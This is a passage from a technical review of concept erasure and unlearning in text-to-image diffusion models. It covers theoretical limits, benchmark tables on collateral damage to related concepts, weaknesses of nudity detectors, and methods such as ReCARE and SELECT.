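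The general proof uses any number $N$ of datasets that produce the same model but have very different retrained versions. The procedure's output follows a single distribution, which has to resemble all $N$ retrained versions, so it has to assign some probability near each one. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the error in the guarantee has to be at least roughly $\log N$, provided that requests to delete nothing reliably leave the model almost unchanged.

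A hard-margin support vector machine separates two classes by the widest possible gap. Deleting a single training example can change the retrained model by any amount, so no fixed guarantee can cover every dataset.

A learner could avoid the problem by storing its whole dataset inside the model, so Radić and colleagues ask how much a model has to store to support later deletions. In one construction, the learner from the example receives $n$ data points from $N$ possible values, and its ordinary output contains $\log(N/n)$ bits about the data. Supporting deletions of up to $m$ points requires storing about $m$ times as many bits, if the procedure reliably recovers the retrained model. When $N$ is 1,024 times $n$ and $m$ is 50, that is about 500 bits instead of 10. In another construction, for ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear model, the trained model contains no information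 about the dataset, but the information needed to support deletions grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

The same ambiguity could arise for concepts. Suppose two training sets produce the same image model, but one has plenty of donkey pictures and the other has so few that the model learns much about donkeys from pictures of horses. Retraining without the horses would produce a model that draws donkeys well in the first case and poorly in the second. Because the original model is the same in both cases, examining it would not show which result is correct.

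The theorem covers guarantees for all datasets and requests, so a single request may still be easy, and removing horses from a particular image model isn't ruled out. Large models memorize a lot of their training data, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether a removal method could use this. They also haven't applied their bounds to modern architectures.

A developer usually wants a model that no longer generates horses but still generates good donkeys, whether or not it matches a model retrained without horses. Radić and colleagues leave open whether such weaker forms of forgetting need less memorization. The original model can help preserve donkeys because it can generate donkey pictures to train on. Concept ablation, for example, trains on generated pictures of ordinary cats when it removes Grumpy Cat. Preservation lists and samples of the remaining data also supply information that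 a forget-only method lacks.

Two other papers examine methods that rely mainly on the data to forget. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) studies gradient ascent, which reverses training on the unwanted examples, and shows that it often fails when these examples are correlated with the data to keep. Horses and donkeys are a natural case of correlated data. In logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, gradient ascent can leave the model further from one retrained without the unwanted examples than it was before unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that, for models trained in several stages, the result also depends on the order of the stages. Among language models trained in the same stages but in different orders, the loss of accuracy on a mathematics test after unlearning varied by more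 than 20%.

A concept is closer to a distribution of possible pictures than to a list of examples. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, work with distributions directly. Let $p_1$ be the distribution to forget, $p_2$ the one to keep, and $p$ the distribution of the edited training data. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p)$, which indicates how badly $p$ predicts samples from $p_1$. Removal requires a divergence from $p_1$ of at least $\alpha$, and preservation requires a divergence from $p_2$ of at most $\delta$. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same spread, the smallest possible $\delta$ is

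$$\delta = \big(\sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{K}\,\big)^2 \quad \text{for } \alpha \ge K, \qquad K = \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2) .$$

If $\alpha$ is no larger than $K$, preservation can be perfect, because $p_2$ itself is already far enough from $p_1$.

For example, let horses and donkeys be bell curves on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, with their centres 1 apart. Then $K$ is half the squared distance between the centres, or 0.5. To achieve $\alpha = 8$, the edited distribution has to be centred 4 away from the horses. The closest such point to the donkeys is 3 beyond them, on the side away from the horses, which gives $\delta = 4.5$. If castles are centred 4 away from the horses, the same amount of removal doesn't have to affect the castles. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) derives similar trade-offs for several other families of distributions.

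These results apply to editing the training data, not a finished model, where shared weights may add further damage. They show how the damage to neighbouring concepts depends on how much of a concept is removed. If a developer accepts a model that retains whatever can be learned about horses from images of donkeys, its images of donkeys don't have to get worse. But a user might still combine the features learned from donkeys into something close to a horse. Removing that ability as well means making the model's donkeys less like real ones.

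## Experiments on related concepts: what is damaged and what survives

Few of the papers that introduce removal methods measure the damage to the concepts most similar to the target. *EMMA* lists nine such papers and finds that none tested similar concepts. Six tested randomly chosen concepts, which are less likely to be damaged, and three tested no other concepts. This slightly understates the testing, since Kumari and colleagues did check what happened to BB8 when they removed R2D2. But most of the evidence about similar concepts comes from benchmarks that other researchers have built since 2024.

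These benchmarks differ in what they include in a concept. Some treat a subtype, such as a labrador, as a neighbour of "dog" that the model should keep, while others treat subtypes as part of what the model should forget. The same picture can therefore count as a success in one benchmark and a failure in another.

### Thirteen methods on the same targets

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, partly to test their theorem about overlapping concepts. They used thirteen methods to remove "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one target at a time, and wrote four families of prompts for each. Direct prompts name the target. Indirect prompts leave out the name but use words that often accompany it in web captions, such as "jockey" and "saddle" for a horse. Neighbour prompts name related concepts, and control prompts name unrelated ones, such as a cactus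 or a police car. They generated roughly 200 pictures per target from each family, with the same starting noise for the original and edited models.

CLIP then gave each picture the best-fitting of 65 labels. The removal score is the share of pictures from direct prompts that CLIP did not label as the target. For a set $N$ of neighbours, the preservation score is

$$\mathrm{NP} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} \frac{A_{\text{edited}}(n)}{A_{\text{original}}(n)} ,$$

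where $A(n)$ is the share of pictures requested as $n$ that CLIP labels as $n$. A score of 100% means that the edited model draws the neighbours as recognizably as the original did. These are the averages over the five targets:

| Method | Target removed | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
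| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| EraseDiff | 79.4% | 73.4% | 95.8% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 64.7% | 85.7% |
| SAeUron (without "castle") | 78.4% | 59.0% | 89.2% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

SEOT adjusts the prompt's embeddings during generation, EraseDiff fine-tunes the model while balancing removal of the target concept against preservation of the rest, and CPE adds small trained gates to the attention layers.

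No method both removed more than 90% of the target and preserved more than 80% of the related concepts. STEREO removed the targets almost completely but ruined most of the related concepts. UCE preserved related concepts best, but it removed targets unreliably, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across targets. Unrelated concepts mostly survived, so a test that used only random concepts would have missed most of the damage.

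The damage still depends heavily on the method. CPE removed the targets about as thoroughly as STEREO and preserved four times as much of the related concepts. UCE did better than SAeUron at both. Much of the damage in the table is therefore avoidable, even if the overlap between concepts may make some of it unavoidable. The results also depend on the settings. Wang and colleagues ran UCE without its main protection, a list of concepts to preserve, and ran SLD at its highest strength.

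Given indirect prompts, the original model produced the target in 59% of its pictures. The figure fell to 0.5% with SLD and 3.5% with STEREO, but only to 24.5% with SEOT and 27.6% with SAeUron. These are averages, and the results differed widely between targets. The original model produced horses for 75.5% of the indirect horse prompts but castles for only 9.5% of the castle prompts, so there was little leakage of castles to prevent.

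### Whether overlap predicts the damage

Wang and colleagues expected more damage to neighbours when the overlap coefficient $\kappa$ was higher. STEREO's preservation scores do fall as $\kappa$ rises: 32.0% for the neighbours of "castle", 27.6% for "cat", 14.7% for "horse", 13.8% for "bear" and 1.8% for "dog". Five results would match a predicted order by chance once in 120 times. AdvUnlearn's scores follow the same order, falling from 83.1% to 63.1%. ESD's scores do not, because it preserved the neighbours of "dog" best, at 93.5%.

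But another possible explanation is that some of the neighbours Wang and colleagues chose are kinds of the target itself. The share of such neighbours rises in the same order as $\kappa$: none of the six for "castle", one of five for "cat", four of seven for "horse", four of five for "bear" and all five for "dog". STEREO's 1.8% for "dog" therefore partly reflects successful removal, while ESD's 93.5% means that the model still drew puppies and labradors after ESD was meant to have removed dogs.

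"Cat" and "castle" are the clearest tests of whether removing a concept damages distinct ones. STEREO did cause such damage, losing about 70% of the two targets' neighbours. AdvUnlearn blocked every direct request for either target but preserved 72% of the neighbours of "cat" and 83% of those of "castle".

Wang and colleagues later tested four methods on five more targets ("snake", "fish", "tree", "butterfly" and "car"). Nearly all the neighbours of these targets are kinds of the target, such as cobras, trout, oaks and sedans, so the share of such neighbours varies little while $\kappa$ ranges from 0.37 to 0.83. Average preservation still falls steadily as $\kappa$ rises, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. It varies far more between methods, with ESD preserving 74% to 82% of the neighbours and STEREO 16% to 27%.

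Only three of the results that Wang and colleagues break down by target combine more than 90% removal with more than 80% preservation. Two are for "castle", with SEOT and AdvUnlearn, and the third is for "snake", with ESD. After ESD, the model rarely drew a snake when asked for one but drew cobras, pythons and other snakes 81% as well as before, which would be a failure if the goal were to remove all snakes.

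ESD gave a similar ranking on the larger model SDXL, preserving 90.9% of the neighbours of "cat", 85.0% for "castle" and 77.1% for "dog". This again follows the order of the estimated overlap, though with only three targets. In FLUX.1 [schnell], ESD preserved 40.5% for "castle", 37.8% for "cat" and 35.6% for "dog", while unrelated concepts stayed above 95%. ESD removed about the same share of dogs from all three models, between 75% and 78%, so newer models may lose more related concepts for the same amount of removal. However, Wang and colleagues used different ESD settings and trained different layers in each model, so the architecture may not be the only cause.

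Wang and colleagues calculated the theorem's $L$ from the same activation movements that they compare it with, so its nearly constant value for STEREO is only a consistency check. None of their ten targets is a style, a person or a kind of harmful content.

### Look-alikes, similar styles and pairs

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) defines the limits of a concept differently. Its benchmark, EraseBench, treats kittens and tabbies as part of "cat", so a model that erases "cat" should lose them too, but treats tigers and cheetahs as related concepts that the model should keep. The benchmark contains more than 100 concepts related in four ways: objects that look alike; artists with similar styles; members of the same category, such as goldfish and guppies; and pairs that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon.

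Amara and colleagues removed the main concept of each group from Stable Diffusion with five methods. They used at least ten prompts per concept and ten pictures per prompt, and CLIP checked whether each picture showed what the prompt asked for. The first three columns below are averages over ten objects, and the last is an average over fifteen artists:

| Method | Target recognized | Synonyms recognized | Similar objects recognized | Similar artists recognized |
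|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% |

Related styles were damaged more than related objects. Receler preserved about three quarters of the original recognition rate for similar objects but only a third for similar artists. Removing Degas, for example, noticeably changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt. Painters' styles may overlap more than animals do, or CLIP may be less reliable at telling painters apart, since it recognized the artist in only 69% of the original model's pictures.

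The pairs show that removing a concept can damage another that doesn't resemble it. Recognition of the second concept in a pair fell from 88.5% to 57.5% with Receler and to about 71% with ESD and MACE, but only to 86.1% with UCE. The sun and the moon look different, but captions often mention them together, and a model that learns concepts together can lose one when the other is removed.

### Subclasses that survive the removal of their parent

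*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests for the opposite error, removing too little. Its benchmark, Side Effect Evaluation (SEE), arranges concepts in a tree, with 79 everyday objects under eleven broad classes such as "vehicle" and "food". Each object has 64 versions that specify up to three attributes (size, colour and material), as in "a small red wooden car". This gives 5,056 prompts in all. Removing a concept should remove everything below it in the tree.

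Saha and colleagues tested six methods: UCE, RECE, MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn and SPM, which adds small adapters to the model. They removed each broad class and then prompted the model for members of that class. After they removed "vehicle", between 92% and 95% of the pictures still showed a vehicle, compared with 96% for the original model. In seven of the eleven classes, all six methods left the class in more than 80% of pictures. Kitchen items and small indoor objects disappeared more often, but still appeared in at least 57% of pictures.

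Removing "vehicle" therefore did little more than disable the word, which nobody needs to use to ask for a picture of a car.

Broad concepts may also be harder to remove because more of the model is involved in generating them. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) copied one cross-attention layer at a time from an edited model into the original and measured how much each layer suppressed the target. For "corgi", a few layers accounted for most of the effect, while for "dog" it was spread over many. They repeated this for 300 objects, celebrities and styles. Within each group, when the effect was spread over more layers, more of the target tended to remain and the result tended to depend more on the anchor.

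Removing a class member by member works better but is laborious. Saha and colleagues removed all 63 variants of "couch" that name a size, colour or material, such as "red couch" and "large couch". The models still drew couches after they removed all the variants at once, but with most of the methods, removing the variants one after another stopped this.

### Attributes that move to other objects

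SEE also tests how erasing a concept affects the rest of a prompt. A typical prompt pairs an object that has an attribute with one that doesn't, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. If "couch" is erased, the model should draw an ordinary plant, but it often draws a blue one.

The original model gave the attribute to the wrong object in 35.0% of pictures. Removing a concept raised this share to between 52.1% with UCE and 61.1% with SPM. Attention maps from one case suggest how this happens. After "bench" was removed from the model, the influence of the word "wooden" in the prompt moved from the bench to the bird beside it, and the model drew a wooden bird.

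A test that checks only whether the couch is gone and the plant remains would miss this error. These removal methods change how the model responds to the noun, but the adjective keeps its own key and value in cross-attention and still has to affect some part of the picture.

### Removing too much and too little at once

The same edit can leave part of the target concept intact and still damage related concepts. After EraseDiff was used to remove "cat", direct and indirect requests each still produced cats in 24% of pictures, yet the model preserved only 66% of related concepts such as tigers and lynxes. In EraseBench, CLIP still recognized half of the target's synonyms after ESD was applied, while its recognition of similar objects fell from 85% to 66%. In SEE, models edited to remove "bird" still drew a red bird, and models edited to remove "blue couch" could no longer draw a blue chair.

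In the earlier single-matrix example, the smallest edit for "horse" moved "donkey" further than "jockey". A prompt about a jockey that used to produce a horse may therefore still produce one, while the edit does more damage to "donkey", which was not supposed to change. The edit affects prompts according to how much they resemble the word "horse", which is a poor guide to whether they produce a picture of a horse. Pham and colleagues also attribute both errors to defining a concept by a keyword.

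Strengthening the edit removes the target concept more thoroughly but does more damage to related concepts, and protecting those concepts can do the reverse. Amara and colleagues removed "cat" while adding concepts to the list of things to preserve. Adding houses, elephants and boats didn't help. Adding tigers and panthers improved the pictures of related concepts, though some distortions remained. But as the list of similar animals grew, cats gradually reappeared. Preserving everything that tigers share with cats also preserves most of what the model needs to draw a cat.

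### Characters, brands and people

Few developers want to remove everyday objects from a model, though these are convenient test cases. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) leaves them out because removing something as general as a car is often unrealistic. Its 33 targets are ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten copyrighted characters and similar properties, and three kinds of unsafe content. Each target has about 16,000 prompts written with a language model, including translations into five languages. These prompts are more varied than "a photo of Mickey Mouse", and even before any unlearning, the model showed the target in only 63% of its pictures.

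Removing Mickey Mouse might also remove Minnie Mouse. To find such neighbours, Moon and colleagues took the 100 dictionary words that CLIP scores as closest to each target and generated ten pictures for each word. This method covers more candidates than a hand-picked list, but it misses any neighbour that CLIP doesn't score as close.

Moon and colleagues also test whether the model still draws everything else a prompt mentions. For example, a method should remove Mickey Mouse from a street scene but leave the street. A language model lists the other objects in the prompt, and a second model checks whether each appears in the picture. They compared seven methods on these and other measures, and none was best on all of them.

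*EMMA* has the widest range of targets, with 206: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 styles, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. Besides prompts that name the target, it uses ten synonyms or nicknames and ten descriptions for each, such as "a loyal companion with a wagging tail" for a dog. Most of the five methods tested did noticeably worse on these indirect prompts than on prompts that name the target. Most also preserved the five concepts most similar to the target less well than random concepts, though their FID scores stayed close to the original model's or improved.

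*EMMA* also measures changes in how a model depicts people. Given a neutral prompt such as "a person", a model may produce pictures that are closer to its pictures of "a man" than to its pictures of "a woman". The removal methods increased the model's bias towards men and white people to varying degrees. A classifier that only checks for a person would not detect this kind of collateral damage.

Yet neither *EMMA* nor SEE includes "person" among its objects. *EMMA* gives one reason: generated pictures of things like backpacks often include people, so it would be hard to tell whether "person" had been removed. Two of the largest tests of related concepts therefore don't measure whether a model can still draw people in general, which is the related concept that matters most when removing nudity.

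### What automatic classifiers miss

All these benchmarks use software to decide what a picture shows. Wang and colleagues' classifier assigns each picture one of 65 labels, which include "stallion" and "mare" as well as "horse". If an edited model responds to "horse" with a picture of a stallion, the classifier may label it "stallion", which would count as a successful removal of "horse". The classifier identified 97% of the targets when Wang and colleagues checked it, but that check compared only the five targets with one another, so it didn't test such close distinctions. For neighbours and unrelated concepts, the classifier's label matched the prompt for only about 70% of the original model's pictures. Dividing by the original model's rate corrects for this on average but doesn't show which pictures were mislabelled.

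Moon and colleagues detect characters and styles with a vision-language model that is first given three example pictures. It was right 83.2% of the time for characters and 82.5% for styles. If its false positive and false negative rates were equal, it would detect a character in about 17% of pictures from a model that never drew that character. Small differences between methods on these targets could therefore be noise.

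A classifier can recognize even a badly drawn animal, so recognition rates can miss damage to image quality. In EraseBench, UCE only slightly reduced CLIP's recognition of similar objects, from 85.0% to 82.7%. But after UCE removed "cat", the score for freedom from visible flaws fell from 87.7 to 72.4, as measured by a model trained on people's judgements of generated pictures. The flaws included misplaced body parts, animals cut off at the edge and blurred detail.

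People also noticed the difference. Amara and colleagues showed eleven participants fifty pairs of pictures of concepts that should have survived the edit. In each pair, one picture came from the original model and the other from the model edited with UCE. The participants generally preferred the original model's pictures and found them less distorted. They were closer to neutral about which picture better matched its label, which is the question most like CLIP's task. The sample was small and came from one institution, but the participants' answers agree with the automatic quality score.

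Benchmarks also give different results for the same method. Wang and colleagues found that UCE preserved 99% of the original performance on unrelated concepts. In SEE, the model edited by UCE drew only 67% of the concepts it should have kept, many of them unrelated to the removed concept, compared with 92% for the original model. Both tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The results may differ because SEE's prompts with several attributes are easier to disrupt, but no one has tested this explanation. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) puts twelve methods and nine measures into one software library to make results easier to compare.

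### Methods that use hierarchies and siblings

Two newer methods respond to these failures. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) addresses surviving subclasses and misplaced attributes. It builds on Semantic Surgery, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and subtracts the target's direction from the encoded prompt whenever a word in the prompt resembles the target. Semantic Surgery can miss "poodle" when the target is "mammal", because CLIP doesn't place the two words close enough together.

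Their method first looks up the prompt's words in WordNet, a database that arranges words by category, to identify a poodle as a mammal, for example. Another rule checks compound nouns as a whole, so that "baseball bat" doesn't count as an animal. After the subtraction, the method adjusts the encoded prompt three times during the first 60% of the generation steps, each time tying the remaining adjectives more closely to their nouns. Generation takes about 1.3 times as long as with Semantic Surgery.

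On SEE, Dai and colleagues report these results for each part of the method:

| Version | Class still shown via its members | Attribute on the wrong object | Related concepts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Surgery | 29.5% | 82.2% | 31.2% |
| With word hierarchy only | 12.2% | 42.4% | 21.4% |
| With attribute step only | 29.4% | 72.0% | 31.3% |
| With both | 10.0% | 38.3% | 30.0% |

The full method brings the rate of misplaced attributes almost back to the original model's 35%, and far fewer subclasses survive than with the weight-editing methods. But the model draws the related concepts it should keep in only 30% of cases. That is low, although Dai and colleagues say it isn't directly comparable with the 53% to 67% for weight-editing methods, because they assembled the set of concepts to keep differently. Using the word hierarchy alone made preservation worse, which suggests that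 covering more of the target again harmed related concepts.

Zhang and colleagues' method, SELECT, uses concepts from the same category as the target both as the anchor and as the list of concepts to preserve. They first compared five kinds of anchor on ten targets, keeping everything else the same. Anchors that overlapped with the target did little damage but left much of the target in place, while unrelated anchors removed more of it and did the most damage. The best compromise was a sibling, a concept in the same category whose defining features exclude the target's. This agrees with Bui and colleagues' finding that close relatives make the best anchors.

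To find siblings automatically, SELECT uses a language model to generate candidates. It discards those strongly associated with the same words as the target, such as "red", "wound" and "stain" for "blood", because these words can bring the target back. It then puts each remaining candidate in the target's place in ordinary prompts. The candidate that reads most naturally becomes the anchor, and the next best form the list of concepts to preserve.

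Zhang and colleagues tested this on nine objects with SPEED, a method that calculates its edit directly, as UCE does. CLIP recognized the target in 45.9% of pictures when the anchor was an empty prompt, in 35.6% when it was a general word such as "sky", and in 0.5% with SELECT. Recognition of synonyms and variants fell from 44.1% with the general word to 7.6% with SELECT, while recognition of neighbours stayed at about 92%. Protecting similar concepts didn't bring the target back here, perhaps because the anchor gave the model something definite to draw instead. But a language model chose both the siblings to protect and the neighbours to test, so the two lists may overlap.

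The gain also depends on the underlying method. With SPEED, SELECT reduced recognition of removed celebrities from 24.2% to 12.7% and hardly affected other celebrities. With MACE, which had already reduced recognition to 2.5%, SELECT lowered it to 1.6% but preserved the other celebrities slightly less well. SELECT also needs a sibling that excludes the target's defining features. A wolf can replace a dog, but the obvious sibling of a nude is a clothed person, who has the same face, body and pose.

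## Nudity as a test case

Nudity is harder to define than an object such as a horse because it is a state of a person and has no sharp boundary with swimwear, art or medical illustration. A prompt can also call for nudity without using any related word. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for an angry woman in the style of the painters Jenny Saville and John Singer Sargent. Some models still produced nudity for such prompts after the concept's removal. But Saville is known for painting naked bodies, so the result could be seen as either a failure to remove the concept or a faithful imitation of her style.

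The word "nudity" also covers many different appearances, so Pham and colleagues used 20 sets of prompts when they applied Diversified Unlearning to it.

Nudity is in one respect easier to remove than an object, because a nude image has an obvious harmless counterpart. Patel and colleagues note that objects have no such natural replacement. To make the counterpart, they generate a nude image, add noise until it is partly erased, and have the model complete it again with a prompt for a harmless version. The two images share a layout and differ mainly in the nudity, so training can teach the model to favour the harmless one.

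### How researchers count nudity

Most papers use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) to test nudity removal. Schramowski and colleagues collected its 4,703 prompts to test Safe Latent Diffusion. The prompts cover seven kinds of content, including violence and hate, so many have little to do with nudity. Researchers generate one picture per prompt and run it through NudeNet, a detector that finds body parts and labels them as covered or exposed. Gandikota and colleagues counted nine of its 16 labels, all for exposed parts. Researchers usually report the total number of detections, and one picture can contribute several.

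The number of nudity detections depends on which body parts are counted and on the detector's confidence threshold. Cassano and colleagues counted eight parts at a threshold of 0.6 and found 743 detections for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of these, 381 were armpits, bellies or feet, which are also visible on a person in a bikini. Kim and colleagues counted six parts at a threshold of 0.75 and found 209 detections.

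Counts differ even for a single label. Cassano and colleagues found 266 exposed female breasts in the unedited model's pictures, Kim and colleagues found 103, and *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) reports 165. Different detection thresholds can't be the only reason. A stricter threshold can only lower a count, but Kim and colleagues found fewer exposed breasts than Cassano and colleagues and more exposed male genitals (49 compared with 7). Detection counts can therefore be compared within a paper but not between papers.

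### What the counts miss

NudeNet overlooks a lot of nudity. In a study of Stable Diffusion 1.4, Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, generated 4,000 pictures per method from prompts for nudity and checked them with NudeNet and a second detector, Open-NSFW2. Five people also judged 2,000 pictures per method, made from 100 prompts of the same kind. These are the shares of pictures that each identified as nude:

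| Method | NudeNet | Open-NSFW2 | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| UCE | 17.2% | 33.5% | 49.7% |
| EAP | 9.9% | 28.6% | 37.0% |
| Receler | 6.3% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| ACE | 5.7% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| ESD | 5.3% | 12.8% | 24.0% |

EAP searches during training for the concepts that most need protection, and ACE trains the model's predictions both with and without a prompt. For the edited models, people found nudity roughly three to five times as often as NudeNet did. The prompt sets weren't identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The methods rank in almost the same order in all three columns, so NudeNet seems more reliable for comparing methods than for estimating how much nudity remains.

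A method can also lower its count of nude pictures by ruining the pictures. To check for this, Kil and colleagues had a vision-language model sort them into four groups: safe, partly nude, fully nude and irrelevant to the prompt. The model's choice matched human judgements for 93% of the 43 pictures in the sexual category. They then tested edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 79 prompts designed to bring nudity back. RECE produced no full nudity, while ESD produced it in 13.9% of pictures. But 45.6% of RECE's pictures were irrelevant, compared with 7.6% of ESD's. A count of nude pictures would rank RECE first, even though ESD produced more pictures that were both acceptable and relevant.

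Kil and colleagues count partly nude pictures as acceptable. A stricter developer would get different results from the same pictures.

### When the person disappears too

Kim and colleagues introduced the CARE score to measure how often removing nudity also removes the person. CARE stands for "co-occurring associated retained concepts", meaning harmless concepts that usually appear with the target and that the model should keep. For nudity, they mainly use "person".

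They ask the edited model for portraits of a person, varying the adjective and the viewing angle. CLIP then compares each picture with the word "person" and with 80 object labels from COCO, and the picture passes if "person" fits best. With $w^*$ for the concept to keep, $\mathcal{O}$ for the object labels and $x_1,\dots,x_S$ for the pictures, the score is the share that pass:

$$\mathrm{CARE} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{CLIP}(x_s, w^*) = \max_{w \in \{w^*\}\cup\mathcal{O}} \mathrm{CLIP}(x_s, w)\right].$$

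Kim and colleagues also had people check the pictures for the concept. Across methods and three targets (nudity, Van Gogh and the tench), the correlation between the CARE score and these human counts was 0.905. The main exception was STEREO, which often produced figures that were too degraded for CLIP to recognize but that people still counted.

These are the results for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first column is the share of explicit pictures from 88 I2P prompts, with five pictures per prompt:

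| Method | Explicit pictures | CARE score for "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.2% | 0.97 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 32.7% | 0.95 |
| SPM | 14.1% | 0.96 |
| ESD | 3.2% | 0.89 |
| UCE | 2.3% | 0.83 |
| RECE | 0.9% | 0.83 |
| AGE | 0.2% | 0.79 |
| MACE | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 0.11 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.6% | 0.36 |
| ReCARE | 0.0% | 0.94 |

ReCARE is Kim and colleagues' own method. Among the others, STEREO left the model drawing almost no recognizable people, and with AdvUnlearn about two thirds of the portraits had no recognizable person. MACE, however, eliminated explicit pictures on this test and hardly affected the concept "person", so removing nudity doesn't have to remove people, at least by this measure.

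The 23.6% figure for AdvUnlearn is doubtful, because the same paper reports only 35 detections for AdvUnlearn on the full I2P set and 80 for ESD, which suggests that AdvUnlearn removed more. The zeros are also partly due to the choice of labels. A picture counts as explicit if NudeNet finds exposed buttocks, female breasts, female genitals or an anus, but not if it finds only male genitals. ReCARE's pictures for the full set had 37 detections, 22 of them male genitals.

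Results for "person" don't carry over to similar words. After AdvUnlearn, the score was 0.86 for "woman" and 0.87 for "lady" but only 0.20 for "human". The edited model could evidently still draw people but often failed when the prompt used certain words.

The score also depends heavily on the program that judges the pictures. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model, the order of the methods changed, although they write that it stayed the same. AdvUnlearn rose from 0.36 to 0.80, the highest score with SigLIP, while AGE fell from 0.79 to 0.12 and the original model from 0.97 to 0.47. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.26. The human counts are therefore better evidence that people disappear than any single CARE score.

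### How ReCARE chooses what to keep

Many methods protect a list of concepts, and Kim and colleagues first tested how much the choice of list matters. They used STEREO to remove nudity with five different lists, then asked each edited model for a person. A person detector found people in 44% of the pictures when the list contained ImageNet categories and in 71% when it contained common English words. A GPT-5 list of harmless things that often accompany nudity gave 68%. It included beaches, saunas and yoga, which are typical settings for nudity but have little to do with what a person looks like. Protecting only the word "person", the obvious choice, gave 64%, while protecting only "figure" gave 92%. Kim and colleagues don't explain the difference.

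ReCARE instead builds its list from pictures of the target:

1. The original model generates 500 pictures of nude people. For each picture, CLIP selects the 50 words from its vocabulary that fit best, and ReCARE keeps the 100 words selected most often.
2. ReCARE measures how far each word's embedding $e_t$ lies from the direction of the target's embedding $e_c$:

$$r(e_t) = \lVert e_t - (e_t \cdot e_c)\,e_c \rVert .$$

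3. It sorts the words into six clusters and discards the cluster with the smallest average distance, which contains near-synonyms of the target. It also discards the cluster with the largest, which contains irrelevant words such as the name "Scarlett".
4. Within the remaining clusters, it leaves out one word at a time and recalculates the cluster's centre. If the centre moves noticeably away from the target without the word, the word was pulling it towards nudity, and ReCARE drops it.

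If all embeddings have length 1, a word with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to "nudity" has a distance of 0.44, and one with a similarity of 0.3 has a distance of 0.95. ReCARE keeps words in the middle range, usually 40 to 70 of them. For nudity, these words include "person", "woman", "figure", "posture", "mannequin" and "Venus".

Training then holds the model's predictions for these words steady and uses them as the starting point for the removal. ESD subtracts the target's direction from the prediction for an empty prompt, whereas ReCARE subtracts it from the prediction for the listed words. A request for nudity should therefore produce something closer to a person than to an arbitrary picture. ReCARE applies this removal to the word "nudity" and to learned embeddings that still produce nudity, which it finds the same way STEREO does. The process takes about 28 minutes on one H100 processor.

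Both kinds of filtering help. Without them, the CARE score fell from 0.94 to 0.88. Nudity was also easier to bring back, probably because the list then protected words close to the target.

But ReCARE drops some words, including "body", because they are too close to nudity. No automatic rule can avoid this kind of decision, and a developer who wants good anatomy might decide differently. Kim and colleagues also took all ten of their test words for nudity from the list that ReCARE protects. ReCARE averaged 0.95 on these words, compared with 0.31 for STEREO, which shows that the protection works for listed words. They did not test related concepts outside the list, such as swimmers or athletes.

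### Objects, colours and positions

After a concept is removed, a model can still draw a recognizable person but fail to follow the rest of the prompt. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) used 16 methods to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested whether the model could still combine objects and their properties as a prompt described. A typical prompt asks for a green banana and a brown dog. The benchmarks T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval score the pictures for colours, shapes, textures, numbers and positions.

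They also measured two effects closer to the target. One was the share of 200 I2P prompts for nudity that no longer produced it. For the other, they had ChatGPT rewrite the same prompts without the nudity, turning an unclothed man into simply "a man", and checked how well the new pictures matched. The last two columns give changes relative to the original model:

| Method | Nudity removed | Combining things | Match with harmless versions |
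|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 32.0% | −3.5% | −6.6% |
| RECE | 97.5% | −5.1% | −12.1% |
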